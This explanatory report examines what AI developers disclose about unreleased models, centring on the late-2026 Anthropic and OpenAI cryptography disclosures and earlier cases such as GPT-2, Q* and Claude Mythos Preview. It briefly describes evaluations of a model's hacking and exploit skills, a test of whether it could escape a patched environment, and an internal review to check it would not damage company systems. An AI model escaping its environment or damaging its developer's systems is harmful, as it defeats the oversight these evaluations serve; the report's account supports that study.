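# What AI developers say, and leave unsaid, about capabilities they have not released

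## What do AI developers know that the public does not, and how can they speak about it?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. In late 2026 the leading ones are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, OpenAI, which makes GPT, and Google, which makes Gemini. These companies sell access to some of their models and keep others unreleased, which means that staff test or use them but the public cannot. Some unreleased models are early versions of a product due within weeks, and others may never be released.

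Besides testing these models, staff use them to write code, run experiments and help build the next model. Using a model for real work inside the company that built it is usually called internal deployment. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal commentary on the European Union's AI law, applies the term when a company keeps a model in-house, either temporarily or for the model's whole life. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) instead counts any model that does "privileged tasks" in the lab, such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can use the same model.

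A model can do substantial work before its release. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the model behind both names had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes in testing before its launch on 9 November. It had also formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) places internal deployment "upstream" of public release, because when a company uses its best model to speed up its own research, choices that no outsider can examine determine which systems the public gets later, and when.

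### Existence, capability and findings

A company with an unreleased model can disclose or withhold three things: that the model exists, what it can do, and what people have discovered using it. Rumours tend to mix these together. Developers often disclose one and withhold the others.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a new mathematical bound connected with the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. The company credited the bound to "an unreleased research version of Claude", which had no other name. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, OpenAI announced before the broad release of its Astra model that it had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, and that only trusted testers would get its strongest abilities in that field at first. A company can make this kind of announcement about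 a model's existence and level of capability without disclosing anything the model has found. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed findings of weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but named neither the algorithms nor the models.

A finding always reveals something about capability, since a model that proved a theorem can prove at least that theorem. But one success shows only the minimum the model can do. Outsiders can't know how reliable the model is, or how much work a success takes, unless the developer adds figures. Anthropic did so for the August bound, reporting that the model first tried 650 ideas, none of which worked, and then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, further instances of Claude that each took part of the job. A capability reveals less about findings. Nobody can learn from a high score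 on a hacking test which flaws the model has found, or in whose software.

Charnock and colleagues want developers to report much more about the models they already use internally, including which tasks the models do, how long they run without human steering, what safeguards surround them and who has access.

### How long the gap lasts

The lag between what a company knows and what the public knows ranges from days to months, depending on what is being timed.

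Developers can publish a finding within days of making it. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula made of three-part clauses can be true, needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the hypothesis and reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Anthropic published the paper on 26 October, California time, after staff had worked with Claude on the presentation. OpenAI announced its own refutation the same day. So for part of October, at least one company knew that a central assumption of theoretical computer science was false while people in the field still relied on it.

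Models take longer to reach the public. Anthropic staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, on 24 February, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). The card, a long public account of the model's abilities and risks, came out six weeks later, on 7 April. In it, Anthropic said it would not make the model generally available. The public first got a model of the same class on 9 June, fifteen weeks after internal use began, when Anthropic launched Fable 5 (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Pistillo notes that an older model, GPT-4, was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release.

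Even these figures slightly understate the gaps, because they count from when staff at large receive the model, and the developer learns things before then. Anthropic saw early signs during training that Mythos Preview would be very capable. These signs worried the company enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour internal review before opening a model to wide internal use, to check that the model would not damage the company's systems. Outsiders cannot measure some gaps at all. The December statement places the cryptographic findings only "in recent months", and both companies are withholding the exact dates.

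It is harder to establish how far ahead the unreleased models are than how long companies keep them internal before release. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who described the internal models as far more powerful than anything the two companies had released. The sources are anonymous, and few outsiders can test their claims. Some public evidence does support them. Mills points out that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis presented that November. Beyond such cases, the public has mostly hearsay. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports a widespread suspicion that the published results were a fraction of what the models had done. It quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson,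 who was "virtually certain", based on what several sources had told him, that the labs were withholding cryptographic "bombshells".

The gap might also become permanent. Mills describes a debate inside and around both companies over whether to stop releasing frontier models and reserve them for internal use. Twenty researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gave a clear answer on what labs would do with models able to do AI research. Half of this small sample expected labs to keep such models internal, and a fifth expected public release. One researcher described a plausible middle course, in which a company trains a large model, never releases it, and uses it to train the cheaper models that it sells.

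### Levels of disclosure

A developer that is asked about an unreleased model, or has found something alarming with one, has options between silence and full disclosure. The table lists the options from least to most disclosure.

| Level | What the listener gets | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Nothing from the company, not even a sign that it noticed the question | Everything, including whether there is anything to hide |
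| "No comment" | Knowledge that the question arrived and that the company chose not to answer it | Whether the claim is true |
| Standing policy of neither confirming nor denying | The rule itself, and the topics it covers | The truth of every claim under the rule |
| Selective denial | The company's word that one particular claim is false | The truth of related claims that the company passed over |
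| Confirmation without detail | The company's word that a capability or finding of some general kind exists | What it is exactly, how the company reached it, often how serious it is |
| Evidence without method | Something to examine, such as test results or a demonstration | How the company got the result, and so how to repeat it |
| Full publication | The result, the evidence and enough of the method to check it and build on it | Little about that result, though possibly a great deal about the model behind it |

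The first three rows are all forms of non-denial, a response that neither confirms a claim nor calls it false. They differ in what a listener can infer from them. If a company flatly denies five rumours and then says "no comment" to a sixth, the change suggests that the sixth is true. A standing policy is supposed to prevent this, but it works only if the company gives the same answer when it has nothing to hide.

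Selective denial carries a different risk. It can become a half-truth, a statement that is literally true but misleads because of what it omits. Suppose a company's unreleased model can break a certain cipher, and the company announces that none of its products can. The announcement is true, but most people who hear it will wrongly conclude that the company has no model that can. A company can leave out details without misleading people in this way if it says openly that it is withholding them, because listeners then know they haven't been told everything.

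Evidence without method differs from confirmation without detail in that an expert can test at least part of the claim, rather than relying only on the company's word and reputation. The Mythos Preview card belongs largely at the level of evidence without method. In it, Anthropic published benchmark scores and findings from outside testers, but described the training data only in general terms, as a proprietary mix of web text, other datasets and material generated by other models.

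Full publication lets readers learn things that the developer did not mention. After OpenAI announced its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, used the parameters in OpenAI's paper to work out when the new algorithm starts to do more than try every possibility. Even the better version of the algorithm searches exhaustively on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes any input that could fit in a computer's memory. OpenAI's paper did not give that number. A one-line announcement that the hypothesis was false would have been just as true, but outsiders would have had to guess whether working software was about to get faster or ciphers weaker.

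Each item of information has its own level, so a developer can be at several levels at once. Anthropic published its 3-SAT algorithm with a machine-checked proof and described the model that found it as "an internal research Claude model". The algorithm was at the bottom of the table, and the model was somewhere near the middle.

### Who hears it

The levels describe how much a developer tells. The developer also chooses whom to tell, and may share a fact in full with one audience and not at all with another.

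Affected defenders are the people who can repair a weakness, such as the maintainers of an operating system or a bank's security team. In coordinated disclosure, a long-standing practice in computer security, whoever finds a weakness tells these defenders first and the public after an agreed delay. Anthropic gave defenders the tool itself, offering Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software infrastructure and restricting its use to cybersecurity work.

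Outside evaluators are specialists who examine a model or a company's safeguards, usually under an agreement about what they may publish. Charnock and colleagues cite a 2026 assessment by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave access to their most capable internal models. The public then learns the evaluator's judgement without seeing most of the evidence behind it.

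Governments' technical bodies test models, as some did with Mythos Preview, and their regulators and security agencies receive information that they keep confidential, which is called regulator-only disclosure. The two companies promptly told the US government about the cryptographic weaknesses and consulted it closely on what to disclose to everyone else and when.

The public comes last in most of these sequences, and it is the only audience that includes rival companies, hostile states and criminals, so developers treat public statements very differently from private briefings. Charnock and colleagues base their proposal on this distinction, pairing a high-level public report with a fuller confidential one for regulators or trusted evaluators.

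### What disclosure is for

An information hazard is a risk that spreading true information could cause harm or help someone cause it. For example, publishing a working method for breaking a cipher creates such a risk. Revealing only that the method exists may also create one, because other people would learn that it is worth searching for.

People who argue about disclosure judge it against three aims: safety, security and public trust. Safety concerns the harm that AI systems themselves may do through accident, misuse or behaviour their makers did not intend, and it covers systems that only employees use. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills. Security means stopping people who mean harm from stealing a model, copying a method or exploiting a weakness before it is fixed. Public trust concerns whether people outside the companies have good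 reason to believe what the companies tell them, and it can be too high as well as too low.

Developers also keep quiet for commercial reasons. Charnock and colleagues observe that details of a new model can show competitors how a company divides its computing power, or that it has begun a large training run long before any release. Outsiders cannot tell whether a developer is silent to protect a product plan or to protect a country's banks.

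## What happened in the encryption disclosures of late 2026?

Between 25 November and 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI went from saying nothing about their cryptographic capabilities to confirming them without giving details. In the same period, Anthropic also published a separate cryptographic result in full, including the method. Reporters, security staff and investors were unsure for much of that time which result a given warning was about.

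### Keys, weaknesses and breaks

Public-key encryption uses a pair of keys. Anyone can scramble a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can unscramble it. To work out the private key from the public one, an attacker would have to solve a mathematical problem that, as far as anyone knows, takes impossibly long. In RSA, which dates from 1977, the problem is to find the prime factors of a very large number, while elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a problem about points on a curve.

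A mathematical weakness is a way to solve the underlying problem with less work than cryptographers had assumed. A working break reduces the work enough that an attacker with a real machine can recover keys of the size people use. Many weaknesses never become breaks, because the remaining work is still more than any computer can do.

In 1994, the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, but nobody has built one big enough to do it. Recht points out in *Cryptopocalypse* (2026) that engineers have yet to factor a number larger than 15 on a quantum computer. Governments are still replacing the old methods with post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. The US standards agency, NIST, has approved two main standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures. Both rely on lattices,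 which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

### Rumour and silence

The rumours centred on Aaronson's *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), a blog post of 25 November in which he said he was "virtually certain" that AI labs held cryptographic "bombshells". OpenAI and Anthropic were uploading proofs of famous conjectures that week faster than specialists could absorb them, and Aaronson reasoned that the same models would find algorithms that break encryption in use. But he was much less confident about what the labs had found, since he had seen no details and nobody at a lab had told him directly.

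Aaronson's *Every call* (2026), a comic dialogue with an invented newsletter writer, posted two days later, is more precise. He had specific information that the labs would soon release a theoretical breakthrough in codebreaking that put no current system in imminent danger. He had also heard endless rumours of breaks that would be dangerous, but he knew nothing specific about them. He took them seriously because earlier rumours about the labs' mathematics had proved true, and because it would be "astonishing" luck if every current protocol survived the new models unharmed. Events soon proved him right about the theoretical result and about the existence of something further. Nobody has confirmed any of the rumoured breaks.

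The companies did not publicly counter the rumours, and Basu and Sabin's 28 November report on the rumours included no reply from either company. By then, speculation had extended to P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Nicky Mouha, a former NIST cryptographer, told the reporters that even a proof that P equals NP would leave most cryptography "theoretically breakable, though not necessarily broken in practice".

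That Saturday the *Guardian* reported that labs were withholding findings that might upend internet security, according to Otto's *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (2026). A group of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry then announced that they had formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) to assess advances in codebreaking. The group was a precaution, but the labs had said nothing, and the announcement set off more speculation as people took it as evidence that such findings existed.

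Several of those cryptographers already knew part of the answer, because Anthropic had sent them and the US government drafts of its lattice results on 16 November, nine days before Aaronson's first post. They were the people best able to correct the wilder rumours, but they mostly kept quiet about the papers.

### The lattice papers

On the evening of Monday 30 November, Anthropic published research that unreleased Claude models had produced. It did so after a person it had briefed posted a hash of the main paper's title and someone else guessed the title from it. The main result is a quantum algorithm that attacks the mathematical problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

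Both standards use structured lattices, whose repeating algebraic pattern keeps keys small and computation fast. The size of such a lattice depends on its degree $n$, the size of each structured block, and its rank $k$, the number of blocks. Cryptographers had expected the number of steps in an attack to grow roughly exponentially with $n$, even on a quantum computer. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the new algorithm needs about $n^{\mathrm{poly}(k)\,\log n}$ steps, where $\mathrm{poly}(k)$ is some polynomial in $k$. If $k$ is fixed, that number grows far more slowly than exponentially in $n$.

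The same formula shows why the attack puts nobody's data at risk. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep $n$ at 256 for every security level and gain strength by raising $k$, which is in the exponent. If the exponent were only $\log_2 n$, for example, the attack would take $256^{8} = 2^{64}$ steps, which large computing clusters can manage. Multiplying that exponent by 16 gives $2^{1024}$ steps. CIRG estimated that the attack would need far more than $2^{1000}$ (a 302-digit number) quantum operations even against the smallest versions of the two standards, and described this scale as "galactic". Older attacks on the same standards need vastly less work but are still infeasible.

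Cryptographers still took the result seriously, because attacks improve. Aaronson's *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) concludes that structured lattice problems no longer count as hard for quantum computers, however much computation an attack now takes. In a later update, which Tsai reproduces in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (2026), Aaronson added that the effect on real encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can reduce the role of the rank. CIRG expected improvements soon but could not say whether they would ever reduce the computation needed for a practical attack. Anthropic said it was "somewhat less confident" in the two standards over the long run. It also reported no better attack on them with ordinary computers. Three companion papers strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, a slower alternative.

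Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, told organisations that already use the lattice standards to do nothing for now, since a team that rushes to swap keys or algorithms is more likely to expose data by mistake than to lose it to this attack. Around midday on 2 December, Woollacott reported in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (2026) that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had likewise told organisations to keep to their existing timetables. That advice was correct for the lattice papers, but within hours officials were urging people to hurry for a different reason.

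### A warning in two versions

On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the US government's own, told the operators of the country's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some cryptographic systems in current use. Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026) quotes the agency calling these discoveries, "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing", a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information.

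The same day, the NSA also signed a calmer text with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. The three bodies wrote that, in their current assessment, the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Officials did not name an algorithm or a company in either text. Reuters reported in *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (The Korea Herald, 2026) that it could not immediately reconcile the two texts, and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately answered its questions.

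Both texts can be true, since a threat can be significant without being immediate. Saying that a danger is not "immediate and widespread" also leaves open that it is immediate for a few targets, or general but some years away. The audiences differed as well. The NSA was writing to people who guard military and intelligence secrets. Adversaries can record those secrets now and decrypt them years later, so even a slow-moving threat calls for quick action. The NSA also had a deadline in mind. Otto notes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) that new purchases for their systems must use quantum-resistant methods from 1 January. But a bank or a hospital reading both texts could not tell which explanation was right.

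The lattice papers were two days old, which added to the confusion. Most browsers and web servers already support ML-KEM, so "currently in use" could have described it too. Otto presented the NSA's push as following Anthropic's lattice disclosure. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, found two clues that the warning was about something else. The NSA had written of "companies", in the plural, and its guidance left the lattice standards unchanged. If the warning had been about lattices, the agency would have been rushing people towards standards it had just learned were weaker.

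Matishak and Martin also looked at the NSA's technical guidance. The agency told operators to find and remove several cryptographic methods it does not approve, including some that secure websites and cryptocurrencies. It allowed larger versions of established algorithms, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, as a stopgap. Officials did not write that any of these methods was broken, and the ones to be removed were already unapproved for national security systems.

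Late that evening, eight companies backed the government's call to upgrade: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. Two of them had made the discoveries behind the warning but did not confirm this until three days later.

### Guesses, leaks and denials

Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, was the first well-known executive to acknowledge a briefing. According to ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026), he wrote, "Yes, it's a big deal," and added that he could not yet give all the details. He advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves needed replacing. That advice is sensible whichever method the finding concerns, but an anxious reader could easily conclude from it that both had been broken.

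Specialists tried to work out from the guidance what had been found. Tsai quotes the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda, who concluded that elliptic curves with 256-bit keys were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", and that RSA and a larger curve might remain usable for a while. Valsorda also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a new quantum algorithm would threaten nobody without big progress in building quantum computers, and the NSA had mentioned none. This second inference is stronger than the first. The NSA had never approved any of the methods on its removal list for these systems, so the list is weak evidence of which one has failed.

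On Thursday 3 December Britain confirmed that the discovery was separate from the lattice research, a fact Washington had left out. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists that it was new, valid and "not in the same ballpark", as Martin reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (2026). It concerned other algorithms in current use, which Whitehouse would not identify. He also would not say whether an attack needed a quantum computer, and he referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA. His agency had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels.

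The same day, the *Financial Times* reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the research had not broken RSA-2048, the version of RSA that protects much online finance. bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) relayed the report to cryptocurrency investors. The news only partly reassured them, because bitcoin's signatures use elliptic curves, and ruling out RSA-2048 made a break in elliptic-curve cryptography seem more likely.

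Bitcoin's price had fallen by more than a quarter by the end of the week, although the available figures come from minor outlets. The price ticker on CoinLab's *Aaronson says AI labs likely hold cryptography breakthroughs* (2026) showed about $60,750 before the NSA notice. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) gave a price of about $43,300 on 5 December. The price then rose to nearly $44,700 but lost the gain by mid-afternoon. It is hard to tell how much of the fall was due to the warnings, since CoinLab's index of market mood was already low, at 11 out of 100, before the notice. Shares in cybersecurity companies rose sharply. On the Thursday, hours after the US warning, the unknown owners of four old wallets, untouched since bitcoin's first year, transferred 50 coins from each to newer, safer addresses. They may have been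 reacting to the warning.

Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, found experts agreed that there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should still upgrade quickly. More rumours circulated on Friday 4 December, including one that P equals BQP, which would mean that ordinary computers can efficiently do whatever quantum computers can. A denial of that rumour circulated the same day.

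### The joint statement, clause by clause

Anthropic and OpenAI published their joint statement on Saturday 5 December. The White House promoted it alongside a statement by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The aim was to avoid repeating what *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) calls the week's "chaotic rollout". The paper's title comes from a US official's attempt at reassurance.

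Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that researchers at each company had "separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. That opening sentence contains most of what the companies confirmed. The word "separately" is important because if two teams could find such weaknesses within months of each other, a third may be able to. But it does not specify whether the two teams found the same weakness. The sentence is also vague about whether the researchers or the models did the work. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) credits the models, whereas the companies credited the researchers and mentioned the models only as what was being tested. The distinction matters because a model that finds a weakness unaided is much more alarming than one that helps an expert find it.

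The companies then said that the weaknesses are "in the underlying mathematics" and "have always existed". Software makers can fix a programming error with an update. If the mathematics is weak, they must at least move to larger keys, and may have to replace the algorithm wherever people use it. The companies did not mention that other people have had decades to find the weaknesses, or that an intelligence agency that found them would not have announced it.

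The companies say the weaknesses leave NIST's post-quantum standards untouched and "aren't an immediate threat to the public". The first denial is clear and useful because it tells every organisation which standards to move to, but it covers only "these findings". Five days earlier, Anthropic itself had lowered its confidence in two of the same standards, in papers that the companies link to further down and describe as unrelated. Readers who stop at the first paragraph therefore get a more reassuring picture than those who follow the link.

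The second denial is looser than the agencies' wording of 2 December, dropping "widespread" and adding "to the public". Governments, defence contractors and banks are not obviously part of "the public", and the companies did not say what period "immediate" covers. Their upgrade plans are more informative. The companies said they are moving the upgrade of their own systems forward from several years out to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing sooner. Otto reports that Google had been aiming for 2029, and Matishak and Martin give 2030 and 2031 as the federal deadlines for the most important government systems. Replacing cryptography throughout a company is expensive and disruptive, so the decision by two companies that know the details to do it in months suggests that they regard the problem as serious. They may also want to set an example or to protect model files that thieves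 would pay a great deal for.

The companies acknowledged some of what they were withholding. They wrote that they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or "exact discovery timelines". They gave no reason for withholding the dates. Without the dates, outsiders cannot check the companies' claim that they reported the weaknesses "promptly", or see how long the government waited before warning anyone.

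The companies did not name the algorithms or say how severe the weaknesses were. Leaving out the severity is more damaging, because readers assume an answer without noticing. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, first took the statement to suggest that the companies' technology was not close to completely breaking any modern cryptography. He then observed that neither the companies nor the government had revealed whether the weaknesses only weaken some mathematical assumptions or break the standards completely. His second reading is accurate, because the companies ruled out only an immediate threat.

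In the most revealing clause, the companies said they had worked with the government in "close consultation on what to disclose and when", while stressing the need to move "responsibly and quickly". Readers therefore cannot tell which omissions the companies chose and which ones officials requested. The mention of speed may hint that the companies wanted to publish sooner, but it is weak evidence. The consultation also weakens the reassurance. The agencies had reached their assessment of 2 December "in consultation with these technology companies", the companies then settled their own wording with the government, and the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner. The three apparent confirmations therefore come from one small group, most of whose members have reasons to prevent a panic. Whitehouse's word "valid" adds the most if British experts checked the mathematics themselves,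 but he was not reported as saying that they had.

In their last paragraph, the companies defended the research. They argued that testing what models can do before release gives defenders time, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries. Johnson took this as an answer to people who want to restrict such research at American AI companies. The companies also promised stronger safeguards, on both commercial and internal models, to stop them from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. By promising this, they implicitly conceded that hiding the findings is not enough, since someone who steals or misuses a capable enough model would not need the paper.

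### Why one result came out and the other did not

| | Lattice result | Withheld findings |
|---|---|---|
| What they affect | ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the standards that organisations are moving to | Some other cryptography in current use |
| Machine an attacker would need | A large quantum computer, which does not exist | Undisclosed |
| Work an attack would take | Far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations | Undisclosed |
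| Who heard first | Outside cryptographers and the US government, on 16 November | The US government, on an undisclosed date |
| What the public received | Papers with the full method, on 30 November | Confirmation without detail, on 5 December |

The companies have not explained why they treated the results differently, but the reason is fairly easy to infer from the table. Publishing the lattice result carried little risk because the papers contain nothing a criminal can use. It also helped cryptographers a lot, since they can look for improvements, test the standards again and prepare alternatives while much of the world has yet to switch.

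The withheld findings concern encryption methods that people rely on today and will need years to replace. If an attack on them runs on ordinary computers, as Valsorda inferred, readers could start working on it as soon as it was published. Even a modest weakness could give other researchers a starting point, and CIRG expected outsiders to improve on the lattice attack soon after seeing it. Defenders don't need to know how the attack works to take the main protective step, which is to adopt the post-quantum standards.

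This argument supports withholding the method more strongly than it supports the companies' other omissions. CIRG had asked AI labs to share what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each. Anthropic could report its failures freely for the lattice work, but for the withheld findings, a list of the systems that resisted attack would help readers identify those that did not. The companies may have withheld an algorithm's name because they judged that the name alone would show every capable rival where to look. If so, they could have given that reason without naming the algorithm.

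### A warning, or a vacuum

On the favourable reading, the disclosures were a responsible warning that mostly worked. The companies told the government before the public, and no method leaked. The NSA, the NCSC and eight of the largest technology companies gave organisations everywhere the same usable instruction, to make an upgrade that governments had been asking for for years. More detail would have been of little use to specialists except for working out the attack.

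Johnson describes the other reading, an "information vacuum" that people filled with "increasingly dire speculation". The public first heard about the discovery from a blogger who did not know what it was, then from two official texts that seemed to disagree, then from a British official and anonymous sources, and last from the companies that made it. In the meantime, some people acted on guesses. Anyone who sold bitcoin on the Thursday did not know whether its signatures were affected, and still did not know after Saturday's statement.

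Each reading fits a different part of the silence. There are good reasons for secrecy about the method, and perhaps about the algorithm. But much of the confusion between 2 and 5 December concerned facts that would have helped an attacker very little: that the findings were unrelated to the lattice papers, that they left the post-quantum standards untouched, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had made them. The NSA had already announced that AI companies had found something wrong with cryptography in use. Officials and the companies could have included those three facts in the same announcement. A security manager who had read on Tuesday that there was no need to act would then have known by Wednesday evening why the advice had changed.

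## How did developers handle earlier unreleased capabilities?

By December 2026, developers had been deciding for almost eight years what to tell the public about models and results they were not releasing. Six earlier cases cover most of the options, from refusing to comment to publishing the full method.

### The first staged release

OpenAI set the best-known precedent on 14 February 2019. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it introduced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). OpenAI published a technical paper, samples of the model's writing and a much smaller version of the model. It withheld the full model, the training data and the training code because it feared people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam.

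OpenAI called its decision to withhold GPT-2 an experiment, said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and acknowledged that other researchers could build the same model. Withholding it would therefore at best buy time. In May the company adopted what it called staged release, publishing larger and larger versions while partners in AI and security research studied the biggest ones. *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a newsletter item on OpenAI's follow-up report that summer, mentions five groups that had already replicated the complete model.

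OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model that November, nine months after announcing it. Other developers had already released larger models, and OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule mainly to give the field a test case. It reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though its partners had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda.

This result doesn't settle whether OpenAI was right to wait. For most of the nine months, people who meant harm had only the smaller versions, unless they built their own, so the lack of misuse is equally consistent with the model being harmless and with the delay having worked. OpenAI also conceded that it could not know of every threat. The evidence is better for the last stage of the delay, which probably achieved little. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, people gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out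 of 10, against 6.72 for the next largest version, which was already public.

### Two leaks

OpenAI's next famous unreleased capability became public through press reports, not by the company's choice. On 23 November 2023, *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough* (Hetzner, 2023) relayed a Reuters report about a secret project called Q* (pronounced "Q star"). Researchers had reportedly warned the board that the breakthrough could threaten humanity, shortly before the board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman. According to BGR's *Did Sam Altman Just Confirm OpenAI's Q\* AI Breakthrough?*, the system did mathematics only at grade-school level, but well enough to make researchers very optimistic.

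OpenAI did not comment at the time. About a week later, after Altman had returned to his job, a reporter from The Verge asked him about Q*, and he answered, "No particular comment on that unfortunate leak." The Decoder, an AI news site, read this as indirect confirmation, since Altman could have dismissed an invented story. It is fair to infer from his answer that some project existed, but not that it was dangerous. Altman still would not discuss Q* in a later interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, and Futurism observed that nobody outside the company really knew what it was.

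Anthropic handled its own leak very differently. On 26 March 2026, *Fortune* told the company that anyone could search close to 3,000 unpublished files from its website. They included a draft announcement of a model called Claude Mythos. Anthropic closed public access to the files, blamed "human error" and confirmed the same day that it was testing a new model with a small group of customers. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who called the model "a step change" and "the most capable we've built to date".

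Anthropic's official confirmation was milder than the leaked draft. In the draft, Anthropic described the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and predicted a wave of models that would outpace defenders. The spokesperson mentioned only "meaningful advances in reasoning, coding, and cybersecurity" and said that Anthropic was being deliberate about the release. The spokesperson did not mention the draft's plan to give defenders early access, which Anthropic carried out twelve days later.

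OpenAI and Anthropic were in different positions, which probably explains much of the contrast. Reporters had learned about Q* from unnamed sources, so OpenAI could wait for the story to fade. *Fortune* had Anthropic's own words, and outside security specialists had examined the files, so refusing to comment would have hidden very little. Anthropic was also close to a launch. The leaked file, which already had headings and a publication date, was marketing copy due out a few days later, though some people trusted it as a glimpse of what Anthropic privately believed.

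### The restricted release of Mythos

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and, for the first time, published a system card for a model that the public could not use. It gave the model's hacking skills as the main reason for restricting access. Anthropic added in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own set of safety rules, had not required the restriction, so it could have reversed the decision without breaking those rules.

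The card describes failures as well as successes. Outside testers found that an early version of the model could complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours. The same version could not complete a simulation of industrial control systems, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, fully patched test environment. Anthropic also reported that almost every success in one test of attacks on the Firefox browser relied on the same two bugs. When it reran the test without those bugs, the model still beat its predecessors.

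Anthropic said the model had found thousands of flaws, in every major operating system and web browser, but gave technical details only for some that software makers had already fixed. It also withheld the explanation for the model's leap in ability. Outsiders had good reason to ask about this, because a sudden jump might mean that AI had begun to speed up AI research. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and concluded that human researchers were responsible. It called this its most direct evidence and also "the piece we are least able to substantiate publicly", since the details were "research-sensitive", though it gave external reviewers more detail.

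By 20 May, security specialists were reacting more calmly than governments, and some thought the wider alarm was overblown, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). The most careful assessment of the claims about Mythos is *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, dated 11 June. It distinguishes between two skills that the public debate had treated as one: finding a flaw in software, and developing an exploit, which is a working way to take advantage of the flaw.

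Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend on exploits, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. It found the evidence on discovering flaws much less clear. In April, 21 large organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline, and in May they recorded 262% more. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, which is heavily audited software.

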